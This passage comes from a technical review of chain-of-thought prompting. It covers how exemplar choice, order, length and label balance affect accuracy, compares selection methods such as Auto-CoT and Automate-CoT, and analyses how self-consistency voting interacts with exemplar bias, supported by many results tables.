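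In the most direct test, *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* added irrelevant numbers to the math exemplars but not to the test questions, and averaged the results for Llama 2 models over ten random draws. On complex problems, only the smallest model (7 billion weights) got clearly worse as the share of exemplars with irrelevant numbers rose.

### Distractors and newer models

More capable models handled GSM-NoOp better but still lost accuracy. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Yang, Huang and colleagues (*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, 2025) built artificial problems with precisely controlled distractors and found that the distractors affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors made models more robust.

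Irrelevant text still lowered models' accuracy on harder material in 2026. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode. The paper concludes that reasoning ability "confers no protection", but its estimates are too imprecise to show that. The models without reasoning lost 2.6 points more, with a standard error of 3.0, so the reasoning models could have a real advantage of several points.

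Some problems may be easier to disturb than others. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) compared reasoning models on altered competition problems, for example ones with an added contradictory premise. In all 20 cases where two of the four main models had results for the same problem, the alteration broke both solutions or neither. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) points out that earlier studies of irrelevant clauses showed that models fail, but not where in the model the failure occurs.

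### Format, task and steps

The best-established role of an exemplar is to show the model a format, which is to write out steps, stay on the question, and finish with a certain kind of answer. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused Wang and colleagues' invalid exemplars with ChatGPT and GPT-4, which scored 79.2% and 89.5% on GSM8K, barely different from their scores with valid exemplars. Shi and colleagues' results also suggest that Codex could solve their problems without an exemplar. Its zero-shot accuracy was only 29.0%, but when it tried each problem containing a distracting sentence 20 times, it got at least one correct answer for 96.5% of them. Newer models seem to need even the format less, and *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* reports that noise in the exemplars rarely hurt their performance.

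Exemplars can also specify the task, and there is good evidence for this when the model can't guess the task from the question. Models perform much worse on base-9 addition, hidden list functions and the sports task when the exemplars are misleading. Each result covers only one or a few models, but the results come from separate groups that used different designs.

It is much less clear whether models learn a sequence of steps from the rationale. In the older models, relevance and order mattered more than whether each step was true. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), a study of planning problems, concludes that CoT exemplars help only when the model can match the example's pattern to the problem, which suggests that models imitate the examples more than they learn a general method. Adding wrong steps doesn't always hurt. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested exemplars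 that show a wrong solution next to the right one and found that they generally worked better when they also explained the mistake.

Text classification is probably more like the sports task than like GSM8K, because its rationales contain the criterion for choosing a class. For example, "should" marks strong advice in the health-advice exemplars. A bad criterion could therefore reduce accuracy more than bad arithmetic does. In the closest test, by Chochlakis and colleagues, scrambling the rationales mainly affected the weaker models.

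## Do methods for choosing exemplars work?

Since accuracy depends on the exemplars, researchers have looked for systematic ways to choose them. The most elaborate method covered here is Automate-CoT, by Shum and colleagues, which has a language model write candidate rationales and then searches for the best combination. Nearly all the results in this section come from OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2023.

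### Order, length, variety and style

Shum and colleagues first tested how sensitive the standard human-written prompt was to exemplar order. They shuffled Wei and colleagues' eight GSM8K exemplars ten times, and the worst order scored 59.8%, 3.3 points below the 63.1% that Wei and colleagues had reported. Since this was the worst of ten orders, the gap is consistent with the modest order effects in the earlier experiments. Shuffling may have lowered the score by less than 3.3 points, because the prompt scored 61.8% in Shum and colleagues' own run.

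A test of exemplar length compared the human-written exemplars, which have two or three reasoning steps, with eight random nine-step exemplars and with the set that Automate-CoT selected.

| Steps the problem needs | Problems | Human-written | Nine-step | Automate-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 326 | 82.5 | 69.6 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 370 | 71.6 | 62.7 | 72.4 |
| 4 | 298 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 174 | 47.7 | 56.3 | 63.2 |
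| 6 | 88 | 29.5 | 44.3 | 42.0 |
| 7 or more | 63 | 20.6 | 34.9 | 25.4 |
| All | 1,319 | 61.8 | 59.4 | 68.2 |

*Accuracy in percent on GSM8K.*

Long exemplars helped on long problems but hurt on short ones, which make up more than half of the test. Shum and colleagues attribute the success of their own set to its mix of short and long rationales. But their algorithm chose that set for its accuracy, while they drew the nine-step exemplars at random, so the mix may not be the reason.

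To test the effect of style, Shum and colleagues rewrote the eight selected exemplars in worse prose, kept the order and the steps, and let the algorithm choose between the two versions of each. It chose the original every time, and the originals scored 2% higher. Shum and colleagues describe good style as formal and detailed, with connecting words such as "so", but acknowledge having no rigorous definition of it.

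### Exemplars that resemble the question

An obvious way to choose exemplars is to pick solved questions similar to the test question. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested this under direct prompting in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* They used an encoder, a smaller neural network that turns each question into a list of numbers, so that similar questions get similar lists. For each test question, their method finds the training questions with the most similar lists and puts them into the prompt with their answers.

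On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 28.6% with random exemplars to 41.6% with similar ones. Some of the gain comes from facts in the exemplars. For example, when the question was which garden inspired the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, one of the similar exemplars mentioned the Persian style.

The gains were smaller on IMDB movie reviews, where accuracy rose from 88.0% to 92.0%, or to 93.4% with an encoder trained on sentiment. Taking the most common label among the nearest neighbors found by the sentiment encoder scored 92.5% without using GPT-3. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, choosing exemplars with a general-purpose encoder did slightly worse than choosing them at random (57.5% against 59.2%).

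The IMDB result is also evidence about label bias. With the general-purpose encoder, the majority label among the three exemplars was correct for only about half the reviews. GPT-3 still classified 92% of them correctly, so it must have answered against the majority label on at least 40%.

### When similar exemplars share a mistake

CoT exemplars need rationales, which most datasets lack. Zhang and colleagues had text-davinci-002 write them, using the prompt "Let's think step by step". With these rationales, accuracy on MultiArith, a set of 600 math word problems, was 82.8% for exemplars similar to the test question and 86.2% for random ones. On GSM8K and AQuA, where people had written the rationales, similar exemplars beat random ones by 0.4 and 3.5 percentage points.

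The reason is that a model tends to make the same mistake on similar questions. Without exemplars, text-davinci-002 got 128 of the MultiArith questions wrong. It still got 60 of these wrong with similar exemplars, and 33 with random ones. In one case, the question was how long a chef needs to cook "the rest" of some potatoes. Two similar exemplars had the same question with other numbers. Both of their rationales gave a time for the whole batch, and the model copied this error.

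Zhang and colleagues' method, Auto-CoT, avoids this by choosing exemplars that differ from each other. It groups the questions into clusters, one for each exemplar the prompt needs. From each cluster it takes the question nearest the center that has at most 60 tokens and for which the model's rationale has at most five steps. If the model's errors are concentrated in one cluster, only one exemplar is likely to be wrong. The method needs no labels, though Zhang and colleagues drew the questions from the test set.

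With text-davinci-002, Auto-CoT matched or beat the human-written exemplars on all ten datasets, by 1.1 points on average. With Codex, it did better on two datasets and worse on MultiArith (93.2% against 96.8%). So its main benefit is saving people the work of writing rationales. Many of its rationales were wrong, including an average of 2.3 of the six for StrategyQA, which agrees with earlier evidence that correct reasoning in the exemplars often matters little.

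### Longer rationales

*Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng et al., 2022) recommends choosing the exemplars with the most reasoning steps. If a dataset has no rationales, it recommends choosing the longest questions and writing rationales for them. On GSM8K, the eight exemplars chosen this way averaged nine steps, compared with 3.4 for the human-written set. Accuracy rose from 48.1% to 55.4% with text-davinci-002 and from 61.0% to 66.6% with Codex.

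Their largest gain over human-written exemplars was 18 points, with Codex on MathQA, another set of math problems. But the human-written exemplars came from outside MathQA, and random exemplars from its training data also beat them, by 11 points.

Fu and colleagues also checked whether the total amount of reasoning in the prompt could explain the gains. On 200 GSM8K questions, 24 exemplars of three steps each scored 51.0%, while eight exemplars of nine steps each scored 58.5%. However, the eight exemplars with the most text scored 57.0%, only three questions fewer than the nine-step exemplars. Separating the steps with something other than line breaks lowered the nine-step prompt's accuracy to between 52.0% and 54.5%.

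Shum and colleagues used nearly the same rule with the same model and got 59.4%, about seven points lower than Fu and colleagues and below the human-written prompt. The two groups used different exemplars. Fu and colleagues also added "Let's think step by step" to their prompts and wrote "Question:" instead of "Q:", which together gained nine points on their validation questions. Either the exemplars or the prompt wording could explain the disagreement.

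Fu and colleagues are also inconsistent about which problems benefit from long exemplars. They write in the text that long exemplars help mainly with short problems, but in a chart caption that short exemplars do better on GSM8K problems of up to three steps. The caption matches Shum and colleagues' table.

### Questions the model is unsure about

*Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes asking people to write rationales only for the questions that the model finds hardest. The model answers each question in an unlabeled pool k times. If it gives h different answers, the question's uncertainty is

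u = h / k

A question scores 0.5 if its ten sampled answers include five different ones, and 0.1 if all ten are identical. People then write rationales for the questions with the highest scores.

This measure is crude for classification. On a yes/no task, a split of nine to one and a split of five to five both give 0.2. Entropy, the paper's alternative, separates them:

entropy = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the share of samples with answer a

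It is 0.47 for the first split and 1 for the second.

Hard questions make poor exemplars if the model has to write the rationales itself. In *Automatic Task-Level Thinking Steps Help Large Language Models for Challenging Classification Task*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2023) chose one exemplar per class that the model had misclassified, then had a model explain the correct labels. Across six tasks, these rationales lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's average F1 from 54.3% to 51.8%. On stance detection, where the model decides whether a text is for or against something, F1 fell from 51.1% to 37.2%. One rationale justified the label "against" by calling it "the closest to the opposite of favor". A step-by-step procedure that GPT-4 wrote and then revised on the same hard exemplars raised the average to 72.5%.

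### Searching over whole sets

The rules so far judge exemplars by some property that should make them useful. Automate-CoT instead tries out whole exemplar sets and measures how well they work:

1. Generate. The model writes one rationale for each of a sample of labeled questions. The prompt can contain human-written exemplars or just "Let's think step by step".
2. Filter. The method discards every rationale that ends in a wrong answer and keeps a pool of 100.
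3. Select. An algorithm looks for the best four to eight exemplars in the pool, depending on the task.

The filter checks only the final answer, so it can accept flawed reasoning. One published rationale reaches the right answer with "$28 - $4 / 2 = $12". Another argues that a minotaur couldn't eat a whole moose because both weigh about 1,000 pounds.

For the selection step, each position i in the prompt has a probability distribution pᵢ over the 100 candidates. The algorithm samples n complete sets T₁ to Tₙ from these distributions, has the model answer a batch of ten training questions with each set, and computes a loss L, which is lower when the model gives the correct answers a higher probability. It then estimates how to change each distribution:

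gᵢ = 1/(n − 1) × Σₖ (L(Tₖ) − average loss) × ∇ log pᵢ(tₖᵢ)

Here tₖᵢ is the exemplar at position i of set Tₖ, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to pᵢ. The algorithm moves pᵢ a small step along −gᵢ. If two sets have losses of 0.4 and 0.8, the average is 0.6, so the update makes the exemplars in the first set more likely at their positions and those in the second set less likely. The algorithm therefore optimizes the order of the exemplars as well as the choice. Finally, Shum and colleagues keep the combination that scores best on 100 validation questions.

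The search can be done without labels. *Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting* scored combinations of rationales on unlabeled questions, using the model's own most frequent answers in place of the correct ones.

Compared with the human-written exemplars, Automate-CoT raised average accuracy over eleven tasks by 2.6 points with text-davinci-002, 2.7 with Codex and 2.8 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of this gain comes from the candidate pool rather than the search, since sets drawn at random from the pool beat the human-written exemplars on average on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, though their accuracy varied a lot. With a pool of only ten candidates, the search did no better than the human-written exemplars.

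### Costs and comparisons

The methods need very different amounts of data and computation:

| Rule | Questions needed | Who writes the rationales | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Thousands, with answers | People, for the whole pool | None |
| Diversity (Auto-CoT) | Unlabeled | The model | A few per cluster |
| Length | A training set | People, for about eight | None |
| Uncertainty | Unlabeled | People, for the chosen few | Several per question in the pool |
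| Search (Automate-CoT) | A few hundred, with answers | The model | Thousands |

Shum and colleagues estimated a total cost of about $4.70 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, assuming 3,300 queries. They also compared Automate-CoT with three other methods on that model, including BM25, which picks exemplars that share words with the test question, and PromptPG, which learns which exemplars to retrieve for each question.

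| Exemplars | Average of 11 tasks | GSM8K | StrategyQA | e-SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 73.6 | 63.1 | 59.7 | 80.9 | 85.3 |
| Similarity (BM25) | 72.6 | 64.2 | 58.9 | 76.3 | 87.2 |
| Learned retrieval (PromptPG) | 74.0 | 66.6 | 60.2 | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| Clustering | 73.8 | 66.4 | 60.0 | 78.4 | 84.1 |
| Automate-CoT | 76.4 | 68.0 | 64.5 | 81.4 | 87.7 |

*Accuracy in percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo.*

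All three alternatives beat the human-written prompt on GSM8K but did worse on e-SNLI, a three-class task. PromptPG chose from only 100 candidates, which may have limited its performance, since Liu and colleagues found that retrieval improved as the pool grew from 1,000 to 70,000 questions.

In Fu and colleagues' comparison, their own selection rule scored 58.5% on GSM8K and retrieval scored 56.0%, a difference of five questions out of 200. On MathQA, retrieval scored 69.5% and their rule scored 42.5%, but many of the retrieved questions were near-copies of the test questions with different numbers. Each group of researchers found its own method best overall, and the same method can rank differently from one dataset to the next.

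### Does any method control label balance?

None of these rules takes class labels into account. The exemplar sets that the researchers published show what happens as a result:

| Method | Task | Labels of the exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-CoT | StrategyQA | 3 yes, 3 no |
| Auto-CoT | Coin flip | 3 yes, 5 no |
| Automate-CoT | StrategyQA | 4 yes, 2 no |
| Automate-CoT | e-SNLI | 2 yes, 1 no, 3 "not possible to tell" |
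| Automate-CoT | SST-2 | 3 positive, 3 negative |

In Automate-CoT's StrategyQA set, the first three exemplars all have the answer "yes". The filter can also create an imbalance. Suppose half the questions have the answer "yes", and the model gets 80% of those right but only 50% of the others. About 62% of the rationales that pass the filter will then end in "yes", so the model's bias affects the pool. The search might correct this if the imbalance lowers accuracy, but skewed labels can change a model's errors without changing its accuracy much, as they did with Ahmad and colleagues' judge.

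An imbalance doesn't always hurt. Auto-CoT's printed coin-flip set lists three "yes" exemplars and then five "no" exemplars, the kind of run that Wei and colleagues suspected of biasing LaMDA. Yet the method averaged 99.9% on this task. Its rationales state which side is up after every person's turn, so the model has almost nothing left to guess in the final step.

### One exemplar per class

Many researchers avoid the problem by including one exemplar of each class. Du and colleagues tested this rule with GPT-3.5 Turbo on three classification tasks, using exemplars without rationales:

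| Exemplars | Stance (3 classes) | Newsgroup topics (20) | Medical relations (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 46.0 | 14.9 |
| All from one class | 41.8 | 22.0 | 12.9 |
| One per class, easy for the model | 53.1 | 51.2 | 27.9 |
| One per class, hard for the model | 50.0 | 56.3 | 35.5 |
| Most similar to the test question | 51.8 | 36.6 | 47.9 |

*F1 in percent.*

Exemplars from a single class were no better than using none on two tasks and much worse on the third. Using one exemplar per class beat single-class exemplars by at least eight points on all three tasks. However, exemplars chosen for similarity did best on medical relations, where they beat one easy exemplar per class by 20 points, so covering every class isn't always the best use of prompt space.

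Using one exemplar per class is a sensible default, mainly because it avoids the worst prompts. But in Chen and colleagues' health-advice study, moving from one exemplar to one per class helped only when the exemplars had rationales. With rationales, the rule also makes prompts long when there are many classes, and it goes against Xu and colleagues' advice when one class is rare.

### Other models and small samples

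An exemplar set that works well for one model may do little for another. On StrategyQA, Fu and colleagues' long exemplars raised text-davinci-002's accuracy by 10.1 points over the human-written prompt, but raised Codex's by only 0.8. On smaller models, such as the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, long exemplars did not help meaningfully.

Tuning on little data can also lead to overfitting, because the standard error of a score on 100 validation questions is larger than Automate-CoT's average gain. But Shum and colleagues found little sign of this. When they repeated the search with three different training samples, accuracy on the GSM8K test set stayed between 67.3% and 67.9%. The exemplars they tuned on GSM8K also beat the human-written ones on three other collections of math problems.

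Newer selection methods try to adapt the prompt to each question. *CDW-CoT* (2025) criticizes Auto-CoT for using the same exemplars for a whole dataset. CDW-CoT combines clustering with prompt optimization and weights the exemplar probabilities by each test question's distance from the clusters. But *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* reports that on stronger models, even selected exemplars don't beat zero-shot CoT prompting.

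## Does self-consistency decoding reduce the dependence on exemplars?

A selection method looks for a better exemplar set. Self-consistency decoding keeps the set and has the model answer the same question many times. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed it as a replacement for greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token and so produces a single answer. It works in four steps:

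1. Put one CoT exemplar set and the question into a prompt.
2. Sample m rationales at a temperature above zero. The temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely token, so the rationales differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each rationale.
4. Return the most frequent answer.

In one example, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. PaLM 540B, decoding greedily, subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled rationales reached the correct answer, 25, by different reasoning. Self-consistency relies on correct rationales agreeing on an answer while wrong ones reach different answers.

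With 40 samples per question, PaLM's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA. Weighting each vote by the probability of its rationale did no better than counting all votes equally. The researchers advise starting with five or ten samples, which give most of the gain.

### What a vote does to a small majority

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five independent samples is right with probability p. The majority is right if at least three samples are:

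P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.6 this is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68. For p = 0.4 it is 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.32. More samples push both numbers further from 50%:

| Samples | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 41 | 90% | 10% |

*Chance that the majority is right.*

Voting therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already favors under that prompt. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the vote as a Monte Carlo estimate of the model's answer distribution, meaning one made from random samples. In the notation used earlier, that distribution is p(y | E, x), and every sample uses the same exemplar set E. Taking more samples reduces the noise from sampling rationales, but not any bias due to E.

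Self-consistency can increase the dependence on exemplars. In the earlier example of labels biasing a model's answers, changing from balanced to mostly "yes" exemplars raised the probability of "yes" from 0.41 to 0.59, a difference of 18 percentage points with a single sample. With a majority vote over 41 samples, the balanced prompt produces "yes" about 12% of the time and the skewed one about 88%, a difference of 76 points.

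Voting can also narrow the accuracy gap between two prompts. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 with one exemplar set and 0.9 with another, voting over 41 samples shrinks the 30-point gap to about 10 points, because the right answer is the most likely one under both prompts. So the effect on a whole test depends on how many questions have a different most likely answer when the exemplars change.

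The number of possible answers also matters. A correct number with a probability of only 0.4 will nearly always win a vote over 41 samples if the wrong answers are spread over ten other numbers at 0.06 each. With two classes, all the wrong votes go to the same label, so a correct label with a probability of 0.4 will usually lose. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) states that, with enough samples, the vote settles on the most likely answer, whether or not that answer is acceptable.

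Voting can raise average accuracy and still hurt on many questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from one fixed prompt for each of the 198 four-option, graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. For Qwen2.5 7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions. The largest loss on a question was 47 points, and a few questions gained as much as 66. Voting also does not remove positional bias, a model's tendency to favor information in certain parts of a long text. *Self-Consistency Falls Short!* (2024) found, in 651 experiments with eight models on long texts, that voting failed to improve performance and often lowered it.

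### Does voting narrow the gap between exemplar sets?

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested robustness to the prompt on GSM8K in two ways. They wrote three different exemplar sets for PaLM, and they tested LaMDA with exemplars in which they had replaced the numbers in the rationales with random ones, leaving only the final answers correct.

| Model | Exemplars | One greedy answer | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
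| PaLM 540B | Set 1 | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| PaLM 540B | Set 2 | 54.6 | 72.1 |
| PaLM 540B | Set 3 | 54.0 | 70.4 |
| LaMDA 137B | Correct numbers | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| LaMDA 137B | Random numbers | 14.9 | 23.4 |

*Accuracy in percent on GSM8K.*

The researchers conclude that self-consistency is robust to different and imperfect prompts. Voting did add 16 to 18 points with each of PaLM's three exemplar sets, and LaMDA scored higher with damaged exemplars and voting than with correct exemplars and no voting. But voting did not reduce the dependence on the exemplars. With voting, the gap between PaLM's best and worst sets grew from 2.5 to 4.0 points, and the gap between LaMDA's correct and damaged exemplars grew from 2.2 to 4.3. PaLM's increase of 1.5 points is only about 20 of the 1,319 problems, so its gap may not have really widened, but neither test suggests that voting narrows the gap between exemplar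 sets.

Larger differences between exemplar sets also remain after voting. In *Boosted Prompt Ensembles for Large Language Models*, Pitis, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared several exemplar sets using 100 votes per question from Codex. On GSM8K, the model scored 70.3% with two nonsense exemplars, 78.9% with Auto-CoT's, 81.0% with the usual human-written ones and 85.1% with the long exemplars that Fu and colleagues recommend. Fu and colleagues had measured a 5.6-point gap between the last two sets with a single greedy answer per question. Voting may have narrowed that gap to 4.1 points, though the two groups formatted their prompts differently.

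### Varying the exemplars as well

An ensemble combines the answers from several prompts, and it averages over exemplar sets only if those prompts contain different exemplars or the same ones in different orders.

Wang, Wei and colleagues first varied the exemplars without sampling. Combining one greedy answer from each of 40 exemplar orders raised LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K only from 17.1% to 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for 40 samples from one prompt. On PaLM, 40 orders gave 59.6% and 40 prompts with varied exemplars gave 58.9%, compared with 74.4% for self-consistency. When they sampled from the varied prompts instead of decoding greedily, PaLM scored 73.8% with one kind of variation and 75.4% with the other. (Their two papers disagree on which score belongs to which kind.) Varying the exemplars therefore added at most one point to self-consistency. For math problems and prompts of similar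 quality, most of the benefit comes from sampling the rationales.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, found a bigger benefit. They argue that a fixed exemplar set may introduce bias, and their method, DiVeRSe, divides a budget of 100 samples among several randomly drawn sets. These are Codex's scores on GSM8K with a plain majority vote:

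| Exemplar sets | Samples per set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 76.7% |
| 5 | 20 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 79.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 73.0% |

The drop in the last row is puzzling, because one sample from each of 100 sets should estimate the average over sets at least as well as ten samples from each of ten. Li and colleagues conclude that the best results need both kinds of variety, but they don't explain why one sample per set did so badly. The randomly drawn exemplars may also have been better than the fixed ones, which would account for some of the 3.3-point gain from using five sets.

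Pitis and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that changing the exemplars reduces the dependence on the first set. Their "boosting" method starts from one prompt, samples answers to a pool of questions, and treats an answer as correct if enough of the samples agree on it. Among the questions with such an answer, it picks those with the least agreement and puts them into a new prompt with the model's own rationales. After several rounds, it takes a vote over ten samples from each of ten prompts.

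| Starting exemplars | 100 votes from the starting prompt | 10 votes from each of 10 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| Nonsense | 70.3% | 79.7% |
| Gap | 10.7 points | 3.6 points |

*Codex's accuracy on GSM8K.*

The nonsense prompt still supplied one of the ten votes, but the other votes outweighed it. This version of the method needs no labels, though it uses the unlabeled test questions to build its prompts.

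### Classification with few classes or few labeled examples

*Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), from the same Google group, tested ensembles on classification. It used four to six exemplars with balanced labels and took 40 votes in three ways: from one fixed prompt, from prompts with shuffled exemplars, and from prompts in which model-written rationales replaced human-written ones. The exemplars' questions and labels were the same in all three.

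| Task | Model | Direct prompting | CoT, one greedy answer | Vote, fixed prompt | Vote, shuffled exemplars | Vote, new rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (3 classes) | PaLM | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | PaLM | 84.1 | 75.6 | 78.9 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| WiC: does a word have the same sense twice? | PaLM | 67.6 | 65.2 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 70.8 |
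| WiC | Codex | 65.5 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 56.7 | 67.6 |

*Accuracy in percent. In the last column, each prompt had one new rationale on e-SNLI and QQP, and only new rationales on WiC.*

On e-SNLI, all three ways of voting worked about equally well and turned a loss from CoT prompting into a gain. On QQP, voting recovered only part of the loss. In the last row, forty votes from the fixed prompt improved Codex's accuracy on WiC by 0.1 points, while replacing the rationales with the model's own improved it by 12. The model's rationales may have helped because they were better on average, rather than more varied, but in either case the bias came from the exemplars and voting couldn't remove it.

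None of these ensembles would remove majority-label bias. Shuffling exemplars can average out recency bias because the last label varies across prompts, but it doesn't change the label balance, and neither do new rationales. Averaging out majority-label bias requires prompts with different label balances. In the example above, the mostly "yes" set gives "yes" a probability of 0.59. If a mostly "no" set gives it 0.25, drawing half the votes from each gives "yes" an average probability of 0.42, close to the balanced prompt's 0.41.

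A researcher with only a dozen labeled examples can still build such an ensemble. *Exploring Demonstration Ensembling for In-context Learning* (2023) divides the available exemplars into groups, runs one prompt per group and combines the label probabilities. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) shuffles the exemplars into five orders and adds up the probabilities. Both use direct prompting, so the model answers one short query per prompt instead of generating many long rationales.

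*Stable LLM Ensemble* (Niimi, 2025) tested an ensemble of five one-shot prompts, each with a different exemplar. Llama 3.1 8B rated 1,000 restaurant reviews from one to five stars, and the ensemble took the median of the five ratings. With random exemplars and a temperature of 0.8, the single prompts had macro-F1 scores from 0.492 to 0.591, and the ensemble scored 0.596. With exemplars chosen from the centers of five clusters and a temperature of 1.5, the single prompts scored from 0.193 to 0.623, and the ensemble scored 0.636. One prompt containing all five cluster exemplars scored at most 0.525.

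An ensemble that roughly matches its best member is useful when there are too few labeled examples to identify that member. But in one of Niimi's four settings, the ensemble scored 0.557, below the best single prompt's 0.592. Each prompt had its own random seed, and Niimi didn't test five samples from a single prompt, so the effect of different exemplars is confounded with that of sampling. The F1 scores printed for each star rating don't average to the reported macro-F1, so the exact figures are doubtful.

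For a task with two or three classes, these results suggest that voting on one prompt makes sense when the rationales vary and the model usually gets the answer right, but that if the model leans towards one class, it is better to draw some of the samples from prompts whose exemplar sets have different majority labels. Voting on one prompt takes no extra labeled data. In Ahmad and colleagues' one-shot tests on video questions, however, accuracy varied by 18 points across five exemplar draws, and voting within any one prompt could not average out that variation.

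### What voting still adds on newer models

Voting still helps newer models, but by fewer points, because they make fewer mistakes. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) measured the gain for small open Qwen2.5 models, and *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) measured it for Google's Gemini 2.5. The table compares these results with PaLM's from 2022. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

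| Model | Task | One answer | After voting | Samples | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | GSM8K | 56.5 | 74.4 | 40 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 70.1 | 80.9 | 16 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 90.1 | 93.4 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH-500 | 67.9 | 74.4 | 16 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MATH-500 | 98.0 | 99.6 | 15 | 80% |

*Accuracy in percent.*

Token use rises almost in proportion to the number of samples. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B generated 285 tokens per question with one sample and 4,560 with 16. Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 15 times the tokens for its 1.6-point gain, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used about 20 times the tokens for a 0.4-point gain on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Loo's study is small, with 250 questions for Flash-Lite, and used a second model to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes.

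Reasoning models, which write a long rationale by default, tend to repeat their mistakes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights and prompt the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On GPQA Diamond, the probability of a match rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Voting is then less able to correct errors, especially when there are only a few answer options.

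Reasoning also made errors less common, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, but in both groups this removed about a quarter of the remaining errors. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by signals of the model's confidence. None of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

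Agreement among samples is also a weaker sign of correctness than the early results suggested. Wang, Wei and colleagues had found that LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K rose with the share of samples that agreed. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples from newer models, 50 per question. According to Althoubi's summary, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA Diamond when more than 80% of its samples agreed. A skewed prompt can also produce high agreement, so a user who sees 45 of 50 votes for one class can't assume that the label is right.

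Bahuguna, Loo and Althoubi each kept the prompt fixed, so their results can't show whether voting narrows the gap between exemplar sets on newer models. The closest evidence comes from *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), which varied the prompt's instructions rather than its exemplars. Qwen3.5 35B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B judged whether proofs were correct, and 12 prompts that each targeted a different aspect of correctness gave more accurate and more stable verdicts than the best single prompt repeated 12 times. Votes from the repeated prompt were highly correlated, and on uncertain proofs their total stayed near the threshold and the verdict flipped between runs.

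## How far can a reported prompting gain be trusted?

A reported gain is the difference between two scores, both of which depend on the researchers' choices. Sensitivity to exemplars can inflate this difference in three ways. The new prompt may use exemplars that happen to work well. The researchers may have tried several sets and reported the one that scored best on the test questions. Or they may have put more work into the new prompt than into the baseline.

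### One lucky exemplar set

In tests on video questions, Ahmad and colleagues drew five exemplars at random from the NExT-QA training data, put each into its own one-shot prompt, and reused the same five on MSVD-QA. Without an exemplar, the model scored 55.11% on NExT-QA and 77.72% on MSVD-QA.

| Exemplar | NExT-QA | Gain | MSVD-QA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.20 | +16.09 | 73.12 | −4.60 |
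| 2 | 58.74 | +3.63 | 76.95 | −0.77 |
| 3 | 58.40 | +3.29 | 78.72 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 53.06 | −2.05 | 64.99 | −12.73 |
| 5 | 63.56 | +8.45 | 78.05 | +0.33 |
| Mean | 60.99 | +5.88 | 74.37 | −3.35 |
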